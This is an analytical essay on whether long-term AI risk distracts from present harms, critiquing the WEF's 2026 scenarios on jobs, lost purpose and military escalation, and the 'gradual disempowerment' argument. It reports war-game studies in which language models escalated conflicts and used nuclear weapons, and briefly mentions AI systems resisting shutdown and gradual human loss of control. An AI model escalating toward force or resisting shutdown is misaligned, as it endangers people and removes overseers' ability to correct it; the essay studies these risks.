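Many researchers who work on present harms from AI think long-term risk competes with those harms for attention. The dispute became prominent in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied that year in a *Scientific American* article titled "AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype". The harms they and their allies have in mind include biased decisions by automated systems, fake pornography and misinformation.

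The editors of *Nature* took the same side, writing, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this view and disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered fears of human extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe.

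The objection that long-term AI risk draws attention away from immediate threats remains common. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". Mills (2026) attributed the complaint in her title, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

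These critics share a conclusion but differ on the mechanism. One argument is that public attention is limited, so an hour of television about extinction is an hour not spent on problems such as biased hiring software. Another concerns money and lawmaking. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, argued in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A third argument is that the distraction benefits the industry. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by AI companies. A company that seems to be building something almost too powerful to control may impress investors, and it can steer regulators away from its current products and towards future ones.

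*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. One step is that this talk increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both, and that rapid investment then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did raise investment, more investment would not necessarily distract from present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from them. But a critic who blames talk of extinction for this would also have to show that those executives were prominent because of it, and not because they ran the companies.

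*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms fits the global South well. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were a serious problem before chatbots existed. Such a country may have little influence over how companies in California train their models, but it still has to deal with the false stories its own residents produce with them.

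### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw public attention away from those harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

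Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they occurred.

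The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, whereas it would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The third experiment showed a smaller rise of 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of comparisons.

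One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss the drop on that basis alone. But the same group rated immediate harms as more likely, though not significantly so after adjustment, and the larger third experiment found no drop in perceived impact. Across the three experiments, the evidence for distraction is weak and inconsistent.

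Participants in the third experiment, which measured all the outcomes together, thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two as roughly equal. Reading a few headlines about extinction apparently does not make most people disregard bias, false information or the threat to their jobs.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as settling the matter. It argues that concern about one danger from AI usually strengthens concern about others, and that the claim that one distracts from the others "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

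The experiments' design justifies her caution. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. More importantly, the main outcomes were ratings, and a participant can give two dangers a high rating, but a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. The experiments show that people can worry about both dangers at once, but not whether institutions, which work with fixed budgets, can act on both.

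### Money and lawmakers' time

There is much less evidence on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because an official agenda can narrow while the public's concerns stay broad.

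Events in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether long-term AI risk draws attention away from present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November devoted three of its four risk discussions to subjects connected with catastrophe, and one to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers at length.

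Some of the organisations that seemed most likely to lose funding received more. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a previous grant of $570,000 over five. It also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. These grants are evidence against a sudden loss of interest in present harms, but they come from only one funder, and nobody knows how much it would have given if the public debate had been about something else.

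People who want the public to take long-term risk seriously also have reason to doubt that catastrophe attracts all the attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If that is right, people campaigning about extinction risk need public attention to present harms more than they divert it. They also have a motive to use those harms to recruit supporters, which is unlikely to reassure people who have spent their careers working on them.

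### Measures that serve both aims

The competition matters less where the same measure reduces both kinds of risk. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* makes this case even though it rejects the arguments that AI will cause human extinction. It agrees with people who fear extinction that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes. Its main example is pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them, even after Covid-19.

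Better disease surveillance would help against both a natural virus and one designed with the help of AI. Governments can fund it without first settling the argument about superintelligent machines. The example suggests that long-term AI risk and present AI harms may compete less with each other than with everything else governments spend money on. The essay blames underspending on preparation on voters, who reward spending on relief after a disaster more.

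Some measures could help with both misinformation and the dangers of advanced AI. The World Economic Forum recommends common technical standards for showing where a video or document came from and whether anyone has altered it. These standards could help voters in the next election and help investigators establish what happened after a serious AI accident. Outside testers could also check, before a model is released, both whether it will promote a conspiracy theory and whether it will help someone make a weapon.

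Some work addresses only one of the two risks. Labelling synthetic video will not stop an AI system that resists shutdown, and a woman whose face appears in fake pornography gets no help from research into shutdown. These kinds of work compete for funding, and choosing between them is harder when the budget is small.

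## The World Economic Forum's case: jobs, purpose and war

Section 2.7 of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes three worst-case scenarios for the decade to 2036. In the first, AI raises output but puts large numbers of people out of work. In the second, people lose the skills and sense of purpose that work gave them. In the third, military AI systems start a war by mistake. The Forum also argues that failures in one of these areas would cause failures in the others.

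The essay has 26 endnotes, but several of its most important steps have no source.

| Step in the argument | Support the Forum cites |
|---|---|
| AI displaces workers on a large scale | Two forecasts, one from a survey of employers and one from a news article |
| Income shifts to owners of capital | None |
| Unemployment erodes the tax base | None |
| Jobless graduates turn to extremism | A 2016 book about engineers in jihadist groups |
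| Unemployment damages mental health | A systematic review of long-term studies |
| Reliance on AI weakens thinking | An article on a university website |
| Military AI misidentifies threats | A research centre's study of AI in military decisions |
| A misread missile test leads to war | None |
| Failures cascade and reinforce one another | None |

Readers have to judge these steps by their logic alone, because they have no endnotes and data from 2036 don't exist yet. The missing endnotes don't make the claims false.

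### How output and unemployment could rise together

The World Economic Forum describes an economy in which AI does the work, so output grows while employment falls, whereas high unemployment usually goes with falling output. In this scenario, governments do not regulate AI because they are too worried about falling behind their rivals. Companies then buy tools that replace workers rather than help them. New occupations eventually appear, as they did after earlier waves of technology, but more slowly than the old ones disappear.

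The gains go mainly to highly skilled digital workers and, if AI approaches general intelligence, to the owners of capital. The Forum calls the result a permanently "K-shaped" economy, in which some incomes climb while others fall. People who have lost their jobs, or expect to, spend less, which can cause a downturn even though companies have become more productive. Governments would normally respond by spending more, but they would be limited by interest on their debts and by tax revenue lost to unemployment.

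Tax revenue could fall even if output doesn't. Suppose a company pays a clerk $40,000 a year, and the government collects 30% of that, or $12,000, in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces her with software that costs almost nothing and keeps the $40,000 as profit, which the government taxes at 20%. Revenue drops to $8,000, and the government now has to pay her unemployment benefit as well. This can happen wherever governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Governments could change those tax rates, so the shrinking tax base is partly a political choice.

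Whether lost wages lead to a downturn also depends on what the owners do with their extra income. If they spend or invest it, total demand need not fall. In late 2026 corporate investment in AI was helping to support the US economy, although a boom in building data centres can't replace household spending indefinitely.

The Forum expects political trouble when displacement reaches managers and professionals, who have a political voice, access to the media and high expectations of security. Cities that depend on office work could become a "white-collar rust belt", as angry as the former factory towns. The evidence that this anger would lead to extremism is thin. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog's *Engineers of Jihad*, which the Forum cites, examines why engineers are so common among violent Islamists. It attributes this partly to graduates' frustration, but that doesn't show how laid-off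 accountants in Ohio would behave.

### The two job forecasts

The Forum's optimistic forecast is 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 against 92 million displaced, a net gain of 78 million. Section 2.7 presents these numbers as the effect of AI, which misreads the Forum's own research. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025), where the numbers come from, attributes them to all the major trends in the labour market, including ageing populations, climate policy and trade restrictions. AI and information processing account for only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the displaced ones. Farm work is forecast to grow the most, by 35 million jobs, mostly because of the green transition.

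The method also limits what the forecast can show. More than 1,000 large employers estimated which roles would grow or shrink in their own organisations, and the Forum applied their answers to international counts of workers in those roles. The roles with enough answers cover 1.18 billion workers, and the Forum warns against treating the results as comprehensive. Large employers may know their own hiring plans well, but they seem a poor source for predicting the number of farmworkers.

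The pessimistic forecast is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The endnote cites a May 2025 article on the news site Axios reporting a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei has seen unreleased models and knows better than most people what they can do, but he is not necessarily an expert on how quickly insurers and law firms reorganise their work. He offered the figures as a personal judgement and published no calculation to support them.

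Another AI executive, OpenAI head Sam Altman, told a conference in 2026 that he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by then, according to Barchart's *Billionaire Sam Altman Says OpenAI Was 'Pretty Wrong' About AI Jobs*. He thought his company's predictions about the technology itself had been roughly right.

### What the labour market looked like in late 2026

US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and 178,000 people left the workforce. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when some of them stop looking.

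Other measures also look different from the Forum's scenario. Mint's *US economy unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and that there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. Retirements and tighter immigration rules have reduced the number of new jobs the country needs to between zero and 40,000 a month. Weak hiring therefore no longer implies rising unemployment, and some of the weakness is unrelated to AI.

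The pessimistic forecast could still come true by about May 2030, but job losses from AI would have to run at roughly 15 times a recent estimate. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10%, the lower end of the forecast, would mean another 10 million or so out of work, or about 240,000 more every month. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was reducing job growth by a net 16,000 a month, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*. That figure combines about 25,000 jobs lost where AI replaces people with 9,000 gained where it assists them.

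Goldman Sachs also counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* gives the total for May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count includes announced cuts that may never happen, and it misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It also relies on the employer's explanation, and a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

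Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, suggest that these explanations are an unreliable guide to trends. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness did not fall and recover that sharply in the autumn, and a few large announcements probably account for most of the swings.

Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this number would not show whether AI has created jobs overall, because the two figures cover different periods, many of the construction jobs may be temporary, and a laid-off marketing assistant can't simply start work as an electrician.

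A survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, is more useful because it compares employers that use AI with employers that don't. It covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Of the employers that use AI, 11% had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that don't, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Another 39% of the employers using AI had taken on more staff. Of those that had made cuts, only 9% said AI played a major part and 24% said it played a minor one.

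This comparison is observational, so similar rates of job cuts could conceal some losses if companies that adopt AI were already growing faster. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, an account of the same survey, reports that 71% of AI-using employers expected the technology to have no effect on their total staff over the next year, while 19% expected an increase and 9% a decrease.

### Young workers and slow adoption

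The evidence for the Forum's scenario is strongest for people starting their careers. Goldman Sachs analysed more than 800 occupations and found that in France, Canada and the United States, an extra 10% of exposure to AI was associated with annual employment growth about 0.1 percentage points lower. The effect was larger for entry-level workers, ranging from over 0.2 points in the United States to over 0.6 in Australia, according to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. Employment in American call centres, where AI can already do much of the work, was 39% below its long-term trend.

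The OECD survey found a similar pattern. Among employers where AI had contributed to staff cuts, 47% said that inexperienced workers had suffered more, and only 9% said that experienced workers had. But few employers had made such cuts, so the 47% represents only 1.7% of all employers using AI. Data on staff cuts also leave out any fall in graduate hiring.

Losing a job to AI seems to be worse than losing one for other reasons. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. It classified 30% of them as "likely displaced by AI" because they scored highest on a measure that included their occupation's exposure to AI and their industry's use of it. Since 2025, this group has taken about a month longer than the others to find work and has been about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds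 longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. The study found no significant difference for people laid off before 2023, which makes AI a more plausible cause, but it did not ask workers whether AI had cost them their jobs.

Even the first step of the labour argument, higher output, has hardly begun. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults. Fewer than 10% of people use generative AI for work every day, although 60–75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use it at least occasionally. The OECD estimates that adoption so far could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, but most of that gain has yet to appear in economic data.

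Slow adoption partly explains why so few jobs have disappeared, so the 2026 figures are not very reassuring. Employment could look healthy for years and then change quickly once companies rebuild their work around AI. Goldman Sachs now expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, up from an earlier estimate of 6–7%, according to International Business Times UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'*. The bank expects many of them to find other jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who is generally sceptical about AI's economic promise, predicts net losses of less than 2–4% over five years. Either outcome would be serious for the people affected, but far less severe than the Forum's worst case.

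There is little evidence yet on whether income is moving from workers to owners. US hourly wages rose only 3% in the year to November 2026, the smallest gain in almost six years. Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's jobs report were more hopeful, with 52% expecting to spend a larger share of revenue on wages by 2030 and only 7% a smaller one. But these were plans, and 40% of the same employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks.

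### Purpose, skills and dependence

The World Economic Forum argues that people who lose their occupation also lose status, companionship and a sense of purpose. Governments might replace their income with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but the Forum doubts that money alone would give them a role in society. It fears a "lost generation" that withdraws or turns against governments and technology.

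The Forum cites a good source on unemployment and mental health, a 2025 systematic review by Tom Sterud and colleagues of studies that followed people over time. They found that unemployment was associated with a low-to-moderate increase in the risk of problems such as depression and anxiety, even in countries with welfare states, and that finding work again reduced the risk. But the people in such studies were mostly unemployed while those around them had jobs, so we can't tell from the review whether the harm would be smaller or larger if half a town stopped working and everyone had a decent income. People might feel less shame, and retired people can be content without paid work. The harm might also be greater, because fewer people would be left to run clubs, train apprentices or offer anyone a job.

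The argument about skills doesn't depend on unemployment. A lawyer who has AI draft every contract may keep her job but slowly lose the ability to spot a bad clause. The Forum worries about people using AI as a "second brain", about schools that adopt it without changing how they teach, and about AI companions that leave their users lonelier. Its main source on intelligence is an article by Grant Blashki of the University of Melbourne on whether people are getting dumber as AI gets smarter, which is weak support for a claim about a whole society.

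The employment data suggest a more specific way for skills to disappear. Junior staff learn by doing routine research, drafting and coding, which AI now does well. If companies hire fewer juniors, in ten years they will have fewer experienced people who can tell when the AI is wrong. Each company can save money this way and hope to recruit experienced staff from competitors, but this won't work if the competitors have also stopped training juniors. So far the fall in entry-level hiring has been too small and too recent to show up as a shortage of expertise.

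The most precise numbers in this part of the essay concern pollution. The Forum cites research suggesting that data centres and related infrastructure could cost the United States over $20 billion a year in public health by 2028. That may be a substantial harm, but it has little to do with purpose. This part also covers two other dangers, deepfakes and a gradual loss of control to AI, which raise separate questions about evidence.

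### From a misread missile test to war

The Forum begins its military argument with the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used AI in intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber warfare. As armed forces start using AI for surveillance, logistics and command, a fault that would once have affected one weapon could mislead an entire headquarters.

Keeping people involved removes some of the danger but adds other problems. An AI system acting alone may misidentify a target, learn from data an enemy has corrupted, or behave unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. An officer who checks its output may see what he expects to see, trust the system too much when time is short, or receive a forged order. The Forum cites specialist research for most of these weaknesses, and this is the best-documented part of its military case.

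The Forum then argues that speed is dangerous, because a crisis that once took days could escalate in seconds. It describes its example, a misread missile test, in only one sentence, but the mechanism is easier to judge when explained in full.

Suppose Country A test-fires a missile over the sea. Country B's warning system classifies the launch as an attack and, as B's commanders have authorised it to do, raises the alert level and moves mobile launchers out of their bases. A's system detects the movement but can't identify it as the result of a mistake. A country about to strike first might well disperse its launchers, so A's system readies A's own forces. B's system then treats those preparations as confirmation of the original warning.

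By now, each side has accurate information that the other is preparing to fight. Correcting the first error would no longer be enough, because the preparations are real. If either government believes it will lose its missiles unless it uses them, its next step is to attack. Because each exchange takes seconds, leaders might not hear about the crisis until they have to decide whether to fire.

For this sequence to happen, the warning system has to make a mistake, both governments have to let software move forces without approval, each side has to see the other's moves almost at once, and people have to fail to intervene in time. If these four conditions were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of holding on a given occasion, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But a tense month would raise all four chances at the same time, because governments would watch each other more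 closely, interpret launches more suspiciously and give their systems more freedom to act.

A similar first step has occurred without AI. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and reported a possible missile attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active when officers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In both cases, people had a few minutes to question the warning.

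These cases support the Forum's worry about losing time for thought, but faster machines could also give leaders more time. A system that correctly identified a research rocket in ten seconds would leave them several more minutes than a radar crew that had to work it out. The danger comes from letting the system act on its conclusion, and the Forum doesn't name any country that allows AI to launch nuclear weapons. It says only that countries are starting to use AI to manage stockpiles and in some areas of nuclear command, control and communications. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a president with four minutes and a single AI-generated assessment would have little practical control.

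### AI models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of eight imaginary countries in a turn-based war game. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a more recent test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In nearly all of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, although full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered. Threats more often provoked the opponent than deterred it. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no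 fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The result about deadlines is the most relevant to the Forum's argument, since the Forum's scenario involves decisions under extreme time pressure. It is also a reason for caution, because it shows how much the outcome depends on the game's rules. A model's choices in a game cause no real destruction, and the model may be imitating the strategy books and thrillers in its training data. Human players can be reckless in war games too, so a high rate of escalation means little without people playing the same game for comparison.

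These experiments also differ from the Forum's example, which is a warning system that classifies radar signals, because they tested chatbots playing a president. They are better evidence about AI as an adviser, where an official under pressure asks a model for options and receives a list that favours force. This could happen without an automatic launch system, in any government whose staff use ordinary commercial models.

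### The claim that failures cascade

The Forum argues that failures spreading between work, society and war could also reinforce themselves. It says that unemployment can drive extremism, that distrust of institutions and misinformation increase each other, and that governments use AI surveillance to suppress the resulting unrest.

A sequence of harms reinforces itself only if the last one worsens the first. The labour argument could form such a loop. Companies automate, workers lose income, spending falls, and companies with fewer customers automate more to save money. The Forum cites no evidence for this, but later research by Goldman Sachs provides some. In October 2026 the bank warned that a recession could speed up automation, because technology had tended to displace more workers during past downturns.

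Total job losses depend on how strong the feedback is. Suppose that every 100 jobs lost to AI reduce spending enough to eliminate another 30, those eliminate 9 more, and so on. The total would be about 143 (100 ÷ (1 − 0.3)), which is not a collapse. If every 100 lost jobs eliminated another 80, the total would be 500. The losses would continue until something else stopped them only if each round were at least as large as the one before. The Forum doesn't estimate the strength of any of its loops. Governments and central banks would try to weaken this one by spending more or cutting interest rates.

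The political loops are harder to assess. Angry voters might elect a deadlocked parliament that fails to fund retraining, which would anger more people. Or they might elect a government that taxes AI profits and pays for retraining. Economic distress has led to both reform and extremism, but the Forum considers only extremism because its purpose is to describe the worst case.

War fits least well into the cascade. The Forum's map of survey answers links AI to unemployment, inequality, misinformation and cyber insecurity, among other risks. It shows no link between AI and armed conflict between states, which means fewer than a quarter of respondents connected the two. The respondents may be wrong, but their answers don't support the Forum's military scenario.

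### Whether the remedies fit

The Forum's essay proposes training as the main remedy. The Forum wants governments and businesses to pay for reskilling, encourage new jobs in growing sectors and concentrate on young people, older workers and those in routine service and office roles. This fits the labour market of 2026, in which most displaced workers can still find other jobs. According to the Forum's jobs report, 59 of every 100 workers will need training by 2030 and 11 of them are unlikely to get it. Asianet Newsable's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale* reports that Stijn Broecke, an economist at the OECD, sees no broad loss of jobs but worries that rapid adoption of AI is straining retraining programmes and public employment services.

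Training would help much less in the worst case the Forum imagines. If AI could take over whole categories of office work within months, workers would have no obvious occupation to retrain for. Young people often need a first job more than another course, so the OECD recommends creating more opportunities for them to gain work experience.

The Forum warns that inequality will become permanent without new systems of taxation and redistribution, but its list of actions contains no proposal on tax. It calls for extended support for people who lose their jobs to technology without explaining who would pay. This is a serious omission in a scenario where the tax base is shrinking.

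The proposal to monitor labour markets, public trust and political instability as closely as regulators watch banks is more convincing. Existing data are poor. The US survey behind Goldman Sachs's study of job searches has no question on whether AI caused a layoff, and the Census Bureau changed its question about companies' use of AI in November 2025, so earlier answers are hard to compare with later ones. Better statistics could show whether a cascade had started, though they wouldn't prevent one. They are also cheap, and worth having even if the worst case never happens.

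To address the loss of purpose, the Forum recommends investing in "civic, psychological and cultural infrastructure". It doesn't specify what to build, so nobody could check whether a government had followed the recommendation.

The Forum's remedies for military AI are the least adequate. It asks for minimum standards of safety and transparency, which it says would need cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons. But it had already argued that AI is moving too fast for such rules to arrive in time. Its chapter on quantum technology is more specific and proposes talks between the leading powers, a ban on certain military uses and perhaps a treaty with mutual inspections.

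Some simpler measures would address the missile example directly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Governments could extend such agreements to more countries and feed the notices straight into their warning systems, which might have prevented the 1995 alarm. They could also require a person to approve any movement of nuclear forces, so that one system's mistake could not immediately set off another's. A government can adopt that rule without a treaty, but it would then be slower than a rival without the rule.

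## Losing control by small steps: the gradual disempowerment argument

The World Economic Forum calls loss of control to AI the "ultimate threat to societies", but section 2.7 covers it in two short paragraphs. The first describes AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure taking over tasks until influence over the economy, culture and government has shifted to AI. The Forum thinks this could happen within ten years, even if AI improves only in small steps. The second describes how companies that use AI to develop AI may stop understanding their own systems. The Forum's list of actions includes little to counter this threat beyond minimum standards for large-scale decision-making systems.

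The World Economic Forum's claim that small steps would be enough for humans to lose control matters because many people doubt that anyone will build a machine vastly cleverer than humans. If the Forum is right, the danger doesn't depend on such a machine. Humans could also lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, unlike in scenarios where systems act against instructions. The Forum supports the claim only with note 165, which cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. The paper makes an argument and has no experiments or data of its own. The Forum added the ten-year period.

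### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much, though far from all, of what they want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it may matter more that these institutions can't work without people. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

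In the United States, pay for work has stayed at about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them earn it by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. An employer who prefers human staff would struggle to compete, because AI can work day and night, is cheap to copy and needs no minimum wage or social contributions. People who expect AI to take over a profession would also stop training for it, so employers would need AI sooner.

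Kulveit and colleagues trace mass education and wider voting rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police and troops who obey. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. An automated force might never refuse such an order, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it started.

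The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI can produce and spread ideas by itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality with little prompting. But people spread those posts because they found them fascinating, so the example doesn't show that culture can spread without people.

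The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but can no longer steer the economy or the government. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Relative disempowerment needs far fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require governments to let their citizens go hungry.

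### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose AI replaces most paid work in a country over twenty years. The government responds sensibly by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. The table gives invented figures for the government's tax revenue.

| Source of revenue | Before ($ billion) | After ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Household spending | 25 | 20 |
| Company profits, mostly from AI | 15 | 85 |
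| Total | 100 | 120 |

The government is richer than before. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI could enlarge the tax base and pay for better public services, and in this example it could. But the finance minister no longer has a financial reason to build a technical college. When most revenue came from wages, a college that cost $1 billion might eventually have returned $1.2 billion in tax on its graduates' higher pay. Now AI does most of the work they trained for, and the college returns $0.2 billion. A power station for data centres returns much more. The minister may still build the college because voters want it.

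Nobody in the example set out to take power from the citizens, but they lose it anyway. A general strike, which would once have cut off most of the government's income, would now barely matter. But the minister has to listen if the largest AI company threatens to move abroad. Citizens also depend on payments that the government can cut. The AI companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If that persuades the public to accept lower taxes on AI, the companies have even more to spend.

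Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to repair the economy makes people more dependent on the state, which they call shifting the burden. The World Economic Forum worries that unemployment will erode the tax base. Taxing AI could replace the lost revenue but also make people more dependent on the state.

Collecting the $85 billion would not be easy either. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares several taxes in a simulation and finds that ordinary corporate tax would capture almost none of the lasting gains from AI. A levy on AI revenue would capture them, but it would also reduce that revenue. A government would therefore need a new kind of tax, and citizens would have to demand it while they still had influence.

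The closest real cases are *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to help people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf citizens often have generous benefits but little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

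Norway also earns a lot of money from oil and is still a healthy democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Countries that are already democratic when AI revenue arrives may therefore do better than the Gulf comparison suggests. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so oil has not replaced them as AI might.

### Sudden collapse or comfortable decline

A year before Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two routes to an AI catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system. An *accumulative* one builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where no single emission does much harm.

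Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. A healthier world might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one financial markets crash, people don't believe official information, and governments are too busy with unrest at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

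In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions slowly become fragile and then break. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, but one in which institutions may work better than ever while people lose the ability to decide what those institutions are for. Fewer blackouts and market crashes would therefore be evidence against her scenario but not against theirs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both ideas under "gradual loss of control", which hides this difference.

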